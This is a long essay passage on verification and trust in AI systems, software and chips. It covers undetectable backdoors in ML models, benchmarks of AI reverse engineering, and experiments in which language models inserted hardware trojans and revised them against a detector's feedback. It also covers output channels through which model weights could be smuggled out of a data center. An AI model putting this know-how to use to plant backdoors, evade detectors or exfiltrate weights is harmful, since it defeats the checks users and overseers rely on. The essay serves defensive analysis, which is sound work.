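Besides poisoning data, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a model. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that the company could plant a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the loan amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test would reveal the backdoor to the bank.

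"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor. The first works for any model and uses digital signatures. The altered model reverses its answer when the input contains a valid hidden signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This guarantee covers only testers who can query the model but not inspect it, because someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

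The second kind hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data, but it works only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. One of these networks computes many weighted sums of its input, takes the cosine of each, and combines the cosines into a score whose sign determines the decision. An honest trainer chooses the weights in the sums at random, but a dishonest one chooses them so that one secret change to the input shifts every sum by about half a cycle of the cosine. The shift reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision. For example, a sum at 0.1 of a cycle has a cosine of 0.81, and shifting it to 0.6 of a cycle makes the cosine −0.81. To tell these weights from random ones, anyone who doesn't know the secret change would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

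The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Becker and colleagues exploited the same weakness in a chip's random number generator.

Later work has both extended and qualified the theorem:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use.
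- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Even unlimited computing power would give a tester only a small advantage over guessing. They also point out that the cosine backdoor gives its owner little real power, because other people can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.
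- Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels on training examples can't make a trigger rule that is both learnable by the model and infeasible for others to recover. A defender with as many labeled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. Getting examples of the trigger may still be hard.

None of these constructions arises from the ordinary training of a large language model, but the theorem rules out a general test that would certify any model as clean.

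### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to counter backdoors without first detecting them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a small share of inputs that an attacker chose. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, say 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47 = 67 and 30 − 47 = 83 (modulo 100). The program then adds 67 and 83 to get 50. The user never asks for 20 + 30 directly, so the calculation doesn't trigger a backdoor for that sum. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

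The method works because the structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes small decision trees. Nobody knows of such a structure for writing a program or answering an email.

### Repeating the training

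OPEN-1B, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained at the company Gensyn and describe in *OPEN-1B*, is the model that comes closest to a reproducible build. Training is hard to reproduce because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware.

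Gensyn's software fixes the order of every addition, the order of the training data and the way the machine produces random numbers. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit with the published one. The run had about 81,000 steps, too many for one such computer, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights, which is small for a language model, and training it took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary software. A full audit would show that the declared data and procedure produced the model, but not that the data is harmless. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. The auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library. If everyone uses the same infected copy, they could all confirm the same wrong result, as with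 the tampered `strip`.

### Training logs and cryptographic proofs

An approach that takes less computation is to keep a signed log of the training and replay only a random sample of its steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The method slowed training by at most 19% in the main tests on several processors. With 1% of steps replayed, it caught nearly all attempts to add or swap enough data to poison a model, but those changes were spread evenly over the run, and replay alone would miss a single false step 99% of the time.

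The log's signatures come from a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter it. That is a strong assumption if the trainer is the suspect. They also describe a version that replaces this program with cryptographic proofs, but it would be slower.

Such proofs could cover all of training, much as Zebra's prover proves a calculation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), researchers are starting with small sets of additional weights, such as those trained with LoRA, because the large base model stays fixed. Liu and Sharma consider proofs of full training too slow to be practical. One system they cite takes up to a second for each step on a model with only 10 million weights.

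The proof must also cover the random numbers, or a trainer could use the cosine backdoor and still prove that every step was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together. Like a trusted setup ceremony, the second option needs at least one honest participant.

### Comparing independent models

Double-compiling has no close equivalent for models. Two models trained from different random starting points behave differently even if both are clean, so a mismatch between them would not be evidence of a backdoor.

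The software that turns a finished model into something a machine can run is easier to check. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a poisoned build system could put a backdoor back into a cleaned model, and recommends reproducible builds and double-compiling as defenses. These defenses would not catch a backdoor already in the weights.

Independently trained models may still be useful as sources of training data. If subliminal learning needs a shared base model, a developer could avoid it by generating data with a model from a different family. This wouldn't protect against openly harmful examples, which can affect any model that trains on them. The two families may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages, which would be a common-cause failure.

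## Whether AI analysis of programs and chips could end the regress

Thompson's backdoor stayed hidden because people read the compiler's source code and not its binary. The malicious instructions were in the binary, just as a hardware trojan is present in a chip's circuits. An AI that could read binaries and circuits as easily as source code, and never missed anything, would find any backdoor a supplier put in them. A company could then check every program and chip without trusting the people who made them.

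### Reading programs without their source code

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary alone. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested AI agents on this with a benchmark called SRE-Bench. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled these into 262 binaries and added protection against analysis to about half. Each binary comes with six tasks, which depend on its field:

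- **Network protocols:** write a program that can talk to a server in an undocumented, encrypted protocol.
- **File formats:** write a decompressor, given only the compressor.
- **Malware:** remove everything a piece of mock malware has done without damaging the user's own files.
- **Firmware:** take control of an imaginary locked-down chip.
- **Games:** trigger six hidden behaviors that never occur in normal play.

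OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own models on the benchmark without safety filters or spending limits. The table gives the share of single attempts that completed all six tasks:

| Binaries | GPT-6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 262 | 88% | 82% | 56% |
| Network protocols | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| File formats | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |
| Malware | 88% | 84% | 20% |
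| Firmware (only six binaries) | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Games | 68% | 54% | 13% |
| Without added protection, excluding firmware | 89% | 85% | 63% |
| With added protection | 87% | 78% | 47% |

Ordinary users get less help from these models. In tests of the public versions, GPT-6-Astra often refused on safety grounds and produced a gradable result for only 181 binaries. It fully solved 82% of those, at an average cost of $13.50 per binary. Claude Fable 5.1 did well on unprotected programs but averaged only 0.32 of six tasks on protected ones, while GPT-6-Astra scored nearly the same on both.

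The games most resemble a search for backdoors, because each hidden behavior appears only under a rare condition that the agent has to work out from the code. They were also the hardest field for all three models. But the agents were searching for a known number of behaviors, six. A's company wouldn't know whether P contained any, so if a search found nothing, it couldn't tell whether P was clean or the search had failed.

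Repeated attempts help less than they seem to. GPT-6-Astra solved 99% of the binaries at least once in four tries, but the researchers used a private grader to identify the successful try. For 69 binaries it produced both right and wrong answers, and a user without the grader would have to tell them apart. Real programs can also be far larger, with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines.

An older benchmark, BinaryAudit, directly tests whether AI agents can find backdoors. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe hiding backdoors in real network software, such as web servers, and asking agents to locate each one. In the results listed in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 49% of the backdoors, but Gemini also reported backdoors in 17% of clean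 programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% and raised no false alarms.

These figures are weak evidence about current models, because the newest one listed is GPT-5.4. The best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and the SRE-Bench results suggest that later models would do better. But false alarms would have to become very rare, because a model with a 17% false-alarm rate would flag about 640 of the 3,791 command-line programs in the NixOS installer even if all were clean.

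### Finding trojans in chip designs

Some researchers have trained language models to find trojans in hardware descriptions. According to *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a detector called TrojanLoC identified the design blocks containing trojans with an F1 score of 99%. This score falls if a detector misses trojans or raises false alarms. TrojanLoC can also point to the malicious lines of code.

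Such scores can reflect how recognizable the test trojans are. A 2025 contest asked entrants to find ten known types of trojan in netlists. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) presents simple rules for finding these types, such as looking for a long chain of storage circuits connected to a secret key. The rules averaged 2.957 points out of 3 on the designs with trojans and beat a language model trained on the contest's examples. An attacker could avoid the rules by designing a trojan that doesn't fit any of the ten types.

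AI can invent trojans. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models insert trojans into four designs and ran a detector on the results. If the detector caught a trojan, the model received the detector's confidence scores and tried again, up to a total of four attempts. The detector was a neural network trained on 884 clean designs and 3,536 with trojans.

Across four models, 36% of the 64 assignments ended with a working trojan that the detector missed. Sreekumar and colleagues count the rest as detected, but in about 40% of assignments the model never produced a working circuit. The detector therefore caught working trojans in only about a quarter of assignments. Claude Opus 4.5 got a trojan past the detector in two of its 16 assignments at the first attempt and in 11 by the fourth. Four of the remaining five never yielded a working circuit, so the detector stopped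 only one trojan.

In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to insert 15 trojans into five designs. All 15 worked when triggered and stayed dormant through 100,000 random test inputs. The dormancy test is mild, because one trigger requires 16 bits to have particular values while the circuit is in a certain state, and the bits alone would match about once in 65,536 random inputs. Thangellamudi and colleagues also say their trojans evade existing detectors, but they don't report running any. Unlike TrojanGYM, CITADEL doesn't use a detector's feedback to improve its trojans.

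The designs in these two experiments are small: memory controllers, encryption circuits, serial ports and simple processors. An encryption circuit may need on the order of 100,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A larger design has more places to hide a trojan and more parts that a detector could misclassify. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean blocks, a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce about 100 false alarms. Knechtel and colleagues add that current language-model tools don't account for the connections between chiplets or the boundaries between different suppliers' parts.

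Even a perfect reading of the design would not show what the foundry built. To find out, A's company would still have to photograph the finished chip, which destroys it. Better software would save little time, because taking the pictures is much slower than analyzing them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits any analyzer, however intelligent. He proved that if a yes-or-no question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

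For example, suppose an analyzer could always tell whether a program leaks A's data. Take any program Q that only does arithmetic, and build this one:

```
run Q
when Q finishes, send A's data to a stranger
```

An analyzer that could always tell whether a program leaks certain data could also tell whether any program Q that doesn't leak the data itself ever finishes. It would only have to check a new program that runs Q and then leaks the data, because the new program leaks the data only if Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another program finishes. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle an analyzer could track a computer's states until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But even a modest processor has far too many possible states for this to work in general.

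The theorem allows an analyzer to answer "don't know". A's company can then refuse every program that the analyzer can't show to be safe. Linux already does this with eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the kernel. Before one runs, a checker examines the paths it could take and rejects it unless it can show that all of them are safe. As a result, it also rejects some harmless programs.

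Under this policy, B's company has to either make P simple enough to understand or supply a proof that a verified checker can check. That is practical for a program that receives data, uses it and deletes it. It would be much harder for an entire operating system, and a buyer who needs a modern processor can't refuse every design that is too complicated to analyze.

The analyzer would also have to rule out every exploitable mistake as well as obviously malicious code, because an attacker can leave what looks like an ordinary programming mistake and be the only person who knows how to exploit it. Some facts aren't in the program at all; for example, even a complete analysis of Dual_EC wouldn't show whether its designers had kept the link between the two constants.

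### Programs designed to be unreadable

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but is harder to understand. SRE-Bench's protected programs are encrypted, and some decrypt only the parts they are about to run. They also check whether someone is watching them and use the result to calculate the decryption key, so an analyst who deletes the check gets the wrong key. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that these protections only make analysis take more work. The processor has to receive the real instructions eventually, and an analyst who controls the machine can record them.

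An attacker can avoid this weakness by hiding code that doesn't run during the analysis:

```
if the hash of the message is 9c41...e7:
    decrypt the hidden code, using the message as the key
    run it
```

An analyzer can see that some message activates the hidden code, but if the message is long and random, the analyzer can't work out what it is or what the code would do. Gauss, spyware that the security company Kaspersky reported in 2012, contained an encrypted section that would decrypt only on a computer with a particular configuration. Kaspersky couldn't decrypt it and asked outside cryptographers for help.

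In this example the comparison and the encrypted block are visible, so A's company could refuse the program. Cryptographic obfuscation could hide both. With the main version, indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input and one of them is obfuscated, nobody can efficiently tell which one it was. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, though their method is far too slow for ordinary software.

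The guarantee extends to two programs that differ on a single input, provided nobody can feasibly find that input. A supplier could therefore obfuscate either a clean copy of P or one with a backdoor triggered by a secret 128-bit number. If the assumptions hold, no analyzer, however intelligent, could tell in any practical amount of time which one the supplier had used.

A's company could still refuse obfuscated programs, because there is no honest reason for P to be unreadable. The company can't apply the same rule to B's model, because nobody can fully read a large model's weights, even when its developers have hidden nothing.

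### Attackers with the same AI

Before releasing a backdoor, an attacker can test it privately against the AI analyzer and keep changing it until it passes, as the models in TrojanGYM did. A's company could respond by using an analyzer that outsiders can't try, much as Wheeler suggested writing a private compiler.

The defender gains one advantage over time. An attacker can't change a binary that customers have already saved, so it can be checked again as analyzers improve. A backdoor that no analyzer finds in 2026 may be easy to find in 2030. By then the attacker may have A's data, so later discovery is mainly a deterrent, and only for attackers who would suffer from exposure.

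### The analyzer as a trust root

A's company would also have to trust the analyzer. The analyzer runs on chips and an operating system of the kind it is supposed to check, and its weights could contain a backdoor that makes it ignore one particular pattern. Asking it to examine its own weights and computer would be circular.

Whether the analyzer can be trusted matters less when it finds something. It can report the input that opens a backdoor, and anyone can try that input on a clean machine. Some cryptographic attacks found by AI can be checked in the same way. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that an attack that recovers keys within hours is easy to verify, because other people can run the code. More subtle results may need a formal proof, and experts then have to check that the statement being proved means what it should.

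If an analyzer reports that P has no backdoor, A's company has nothing it can run to check the claim. The company could ask several analyzers from different developers, but they may have learned from the same data and miss the same backdoor. It would get better evidence by requiring the analyzer to write a proof that P meets its specification. A small verified checker can test that proof even if the analyzer is dishonest. I think this is the most promising use of AI here, because a more capable analyzer could prove more programs safe without adding to what A has to trust. A would still have to trust the checker, the specification and the computer running the checker.

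### AI and the cryptography behind other checks

Remote attestation, signed rebuilds and most SNARKs depend on cryptography that nobody knows how to break. AI systems are now finding weaknesses in some of it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from July 2026. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

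On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made a more serious announcement, reporting that each company had discovered weaknesses in cryptography that much of the internet uses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so even a perfectly written program has them if it uses the affected methods. According to the two companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to such methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

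The statement doesn't name the affected methods. If they include the signature methods that chip makers use for attestation, an attacker who could exploit the weakness might forge a manufacturer's certificate without stealing any key. A manufacturer can switch to a new signature method in its next product, but it may not be able to replace keys and circuits in chips it has already sold.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are and have to trust the companies.

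In November Anthropic also gave outside cryptographers a separate set of results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the results include a quantum attack on the type of lattice these standards use. At today's key sizes, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. But larger keys would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack.

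CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. If B signed each message with two such methods and A required both signatures, a forger would have to break both methods. This would protect A unless a single discovery defeated both, a common-cause failure.

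Double-compiling, proof checkers and Zebra's verifier don't need these assumptions. But A still has to know that a file or message came from B. If every public-key signature method failed, the two companies would need another way to establish this, such as a secret key delivered in person.

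## Whether verification between AI agents can avoid trusting anyone's intentions

In November 2009, shortly after finishing his dissertation on double-compiling, David Wheeler discussed it on a mailing list about secure programming. Gadi Evron wrote that Thompson's problem goes well beyond compilers, and that the chain of trust could go on forever until people take something "on blind faith". Wheeler objected to the word "blind". He replied that people must eventually accept some components, but they can first check them against a separately made system, and can include the whole operating system in the check. Evron answered that they then have to trust the second system.

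### From unchecked tools to trusted people

Applied to A and B, Evron's argument runs as follows:

1. A can find out whether B is running P only by making some check.
2. Every check uses a tool, such as a program, a chip or a measuring instrument.
3. A corrupted tool can report that all is well when it isn't.
4. A must therefore check each tool with another tool, or accept it unchecked.
5. A has a limited number of tools, so it accepts at least one unchecked.
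6. Whoever supplied that tool could cheat without A finding out.
7. A therefore has to trust some party's intentions.

The first five steps are hard to dispute, but step 6 doesn't follow from them. If A compares the results of two tools from unconnected suppliers, neither supplier could cheat alone, because the results would differ. This holds even if nothing else checks either tool. A could also have made its own tool, or the check could rest on something nobody supplies, such as the speed of light.

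It follows only that some group of parties could cheat without A finding out if all of them cooperated. A then has to assume that no such group has formed, and how safe that assumption is depends on who would have to join.

### Four places to stop

Thompson suggested trusting the people who wrote the software. A programmer with a long record, a career to lose and legal liability gives A evidence that no test of a binary can, and this evidence covers attacks that nobody has thought of testing for. But A is then openly trusting the programmer's intentions, and that isn't enough, because the programmers who spread the Induc virus were mostly honest people with infected tools.

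Wheeler relies on many independent checks. He argues that complaining about trusting others is a waste of time, since nobody grows all their own food. He thinks the real problem with Thompson's attack was that users had no practical way to verify what they depended on. This is a good reply to Evron, because an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, so double-compiling doesn't simply move trust to the second one. However, the suppliers may share a foundry or a software library, or the same intelligence agency may have infiltrated them all. Wheeler's method therefore replaces trust in one supplier with the assumption that nobody has corrupted all of them in matching ways.

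A's company could instead build its own verifier. The verifier can be small and slow, like Zebra's, so the company relies on far fewer outsiders. But it must still trust its employees and the suppliers of its silicon and instruments. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that even national security agencies need years and expensive infrastructure to secure the supply of some ordinary signal processors. Agent A can't build anything independently of its company, because everything it sees comes through the company's machines. B's company also has no reason to let a verifier built by A's company handle its secrets.

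The remaining option is to rely on parties whose interests are opposed. Companies A and B each bring their own verifier, and both accept a result only if the two verifiers agree. B could then deceive A only if A's own verifier also accepted the false result. This is safer than hoping that two suppliers are unconnected, because each company has a reason to expose the other. But rivals sometimes collude when both would gain, for example by deceiving a regulator, and an outsider who has infiltrated both companies doesn't need their cooperation. The method still depends on an assumption about intentions, namely that the rivals won't collude, supported by evidence about what they want.

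### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied what two agents could achieve if each could see exactly what the other was running. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. With these payoffs, each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
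| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives each player more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would get by cooperating. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

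One such program cooperates only if the other's source code is identical to its own. It refers to its own text using the same trick as Thompson's self-reproducing program. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and credits the idea to earlier papers by Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz. It is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

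Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. A proof of S would include a proof that each program cooperates.
2. Each program would find the proof about the other and cooperate, so S would be true.
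3. The logic can establish this from the source code, so it proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves S. Both programs can find that proof, and both cooperate.

This works even if the programmers wrote the two FairBots differently. A practical version would search only proofs up to some length, and Barasz and colleagues say the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the logic they use proves only true statements.

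These guarantees apply to the code the players read. Suppose B shows A the source code of FairBot but runs a program that always defects. A's FairBot correctly proves that the displayed program would cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0, while B gets 3. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup.

A's check on B's code doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose it catches a swap with probability d, and A then defects, so that each side gets 1. By swapping, B expects

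3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d

B gets 2 if it is honest, so it gains by swapping only if d, the chance that the check catches a swap, is below 50%. If a successful swap were worth 100 instead of 3, the check would have to catch about 99% of swaps to deter B. A therefore needs better evidence when it sends more valuable data.

Even a true copy of B's code might not be enough. If B is a language model, a FairBot would probably be unable to prove what B's weights will do, so it would defect.

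### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a country offers a warhead for dismantling. They want to know that the warhead is real, but the host country won't reveal its design. According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the host must be sure that the measuring device reveals no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it displays genuine measurements. Even if the two sides design the device together, it usually stays with the host between inspections, and the host could tamper with it.

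Engineers have often proposed an information barrier, a device that measures secret data but shows only a green or red light. The inspector then has to trust the electronics behind the light. According to Cankaya, three decades of research on electronics that both sides could trust has produced only extremely simple chips.

Random choice can help the inspector more than joint design does. If the host supplies ten copies of a device, the inspector can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host rigged one copy, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector uses it. If the host rigged all ten, the inspector will find out, as long as taking a device apart can reveal the change. This method works much better for simple devices than for modern chips.

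Glaser and colleagues combine random choice with a way of hiding the measurement, which they explain with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too. If the buckets held 512 marbles each and the bags 7, Bob counts 519 twice, so he learns that the bags match but not how many marbles they held.

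In the warhead protocol, neutron detectors take the place of the buckets. The host loads two sets of detectors with the same secret starting numbers. One set measures a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, and the other measures the item under test. Suppose a detector counts from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0, and that both detectors in a pair start at 5:

| Object | Neutrons add | Final reading |
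|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 4 | 1 |
| Genuine item | 4 | 1 |
| Fake item | 6 | 3 |

The inspector doesn't know the starting number, so each reading looks random, but a difference between the two readings exposes the fake. In Glaser and colleagues' simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of plutonium metal with lead or plutonium dioxide.

The host could still give the two sets different starting numbers to hide a difference. In a version Glaser (2015) presented, the inspector therefore decides at random which set measures which object. A rigged pair works only if the inspector assigns the sets the way the host hoped. The chance of this is 50% in one round and 1 in 32 for five rounds in a row. That version uses bubble detectors, which record neutrons as visible bubbles. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016)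 describes another way to protect the secret measurement without electronics or software.

The inspector doesn't need to trust the host's intentions during the measurement, because the neutrons and the inspector's own random choices would expose cheating. But the inspector still has to know that the reference warhead is real and that nobody swaps the detectors. The method suits an object that stays the same, but B's machine could load another program a second after A checks it.

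### Data centers with no jointly trusted chip

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that rival states, such as the United States and China, could use to check each other's large AI data centers: security features in the AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement alone. For now, the researchers expect that a determined state could get around the first three, partly because neither side trusts the other's chip suppliers.

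The layers that rely on people need less new technology. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A government that needs a thousand engineers to cheat has to rely on the intentions of all of them, so the difficulty of trusting people makes cheating harder.

Some researchers want a device that every state can trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding one to AI chips, and says it would have to be fully open source, auditable and resistant to tampering even by states. But *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects chip production well enough. It recommends combining several, with neutral third parties as verifiers.

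Cankaya recommends giving up on a chip that both rivals trust. Instead, each side would trust only its own small devices, and both would inspect simple optical parts that contain no logic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this idea to a gateway through which all of a data center's traffic must pass. The state that runs the data center is the prover and the other is the verifier. The gateway works like this:

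1. The verifier's device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out, over an optical fiber.
2. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, gives the prover a copy of the light. The prover recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out.
3. The prover's device forwards the hashes on its own schedule, so that the verifier's device can't send secrets through their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes didn't change.
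4. The gateway overwrites parts of the network messages where the prover could hide data, using random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, and each commits to its share before seeing the other's.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to a sealed computing facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

The random numbers in step 4 are unpredictable if either side chose its share properly, so each side can rely on itself, like a participant in a setup ceremony. The random checks in step 5 can cover a small part of the traffic. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks will catch at least one false record with 96% probability.

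Nobody has built the complete gateway yet, and the data center's ordinary output could still carry secrets. Recomputing an AI model's answers doesn't always give exactly the same text, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one). For 200,000 processors producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a cheat could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and Cankaya and colleagues expect software that makes the answers exactly repeatable to lower that rate. The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave. Cankaya and colleagues say their design places the "root of trust in physics". That is a fair description of the glass splitters, but people still have to make sure that nobody carries out a disk or installs a radio.

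For the sealed facility, Cankaya's own proposal uses at least three separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. A result is released only if all the computers agree on it. A mismatch could come from cheating or an ordinary fault, and a cheater could claim it was a fault, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate. Cankaya argues that the system doesn't have to stop every attempt, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement won't cheat if the expected loss from exposure exceeds the gain. B faces the same calculation in the prisoner's dilemma.

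States could also use simpler checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips, much as a warhead inspector might sample devices. It also suggests measuring how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometers from the server. Neither method would find an undeclared data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that monitoring how chips run existing models would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

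### The risk for A and B

Suppose A relies on five layers of B's machine: the compiler, the operating system, the firmware, the chip's design and the foundry. Give each a 1% chance of being corrupt in a way that would deceive A. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real risks. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one deceives A is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

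Now suppose B repeats the calculation on a second machine with entirely different suppliers, and A accepts the answer only if the two machines agree. Both have to be corrupt to deceive A, and the chance of that is

0.049² ≈ 0.24%

If there is also a 1% chance of a common cause that corrupts both machines, the risk rises to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0024 ≈ 1.2%

The common cause now accounts for about four-fifths of the risk. As with extra compilers, A gains more by reducing that part of the risk, for example by finding out who could influence both machines, than by paying for a third machine.

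For A's confidential data, however, a second machine only adds another place for a leak, and the risk rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A would do better to put one machine behind a gateway that lets out only answers in an agreed format. A leak then requires both the machine and the gateway to fail. If the gateway also has five layers with a 1% risk each, the risk is again 0.24%, or 1.2% with the common cause.

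This calculation treats corruption of B's machine as a chance event. If B's company wants to steal the data, it can corrupt its own machine, so only the gateway protects A, and A's risk returns to 4.9%. Two independent gateways in series, both chosen by A, would reduce it to 0.24% again. B's company would then need help from someone who could corrupt both gateways, such as a foundry that made chips for each, or from the guards who ensure that the data has no other way out.
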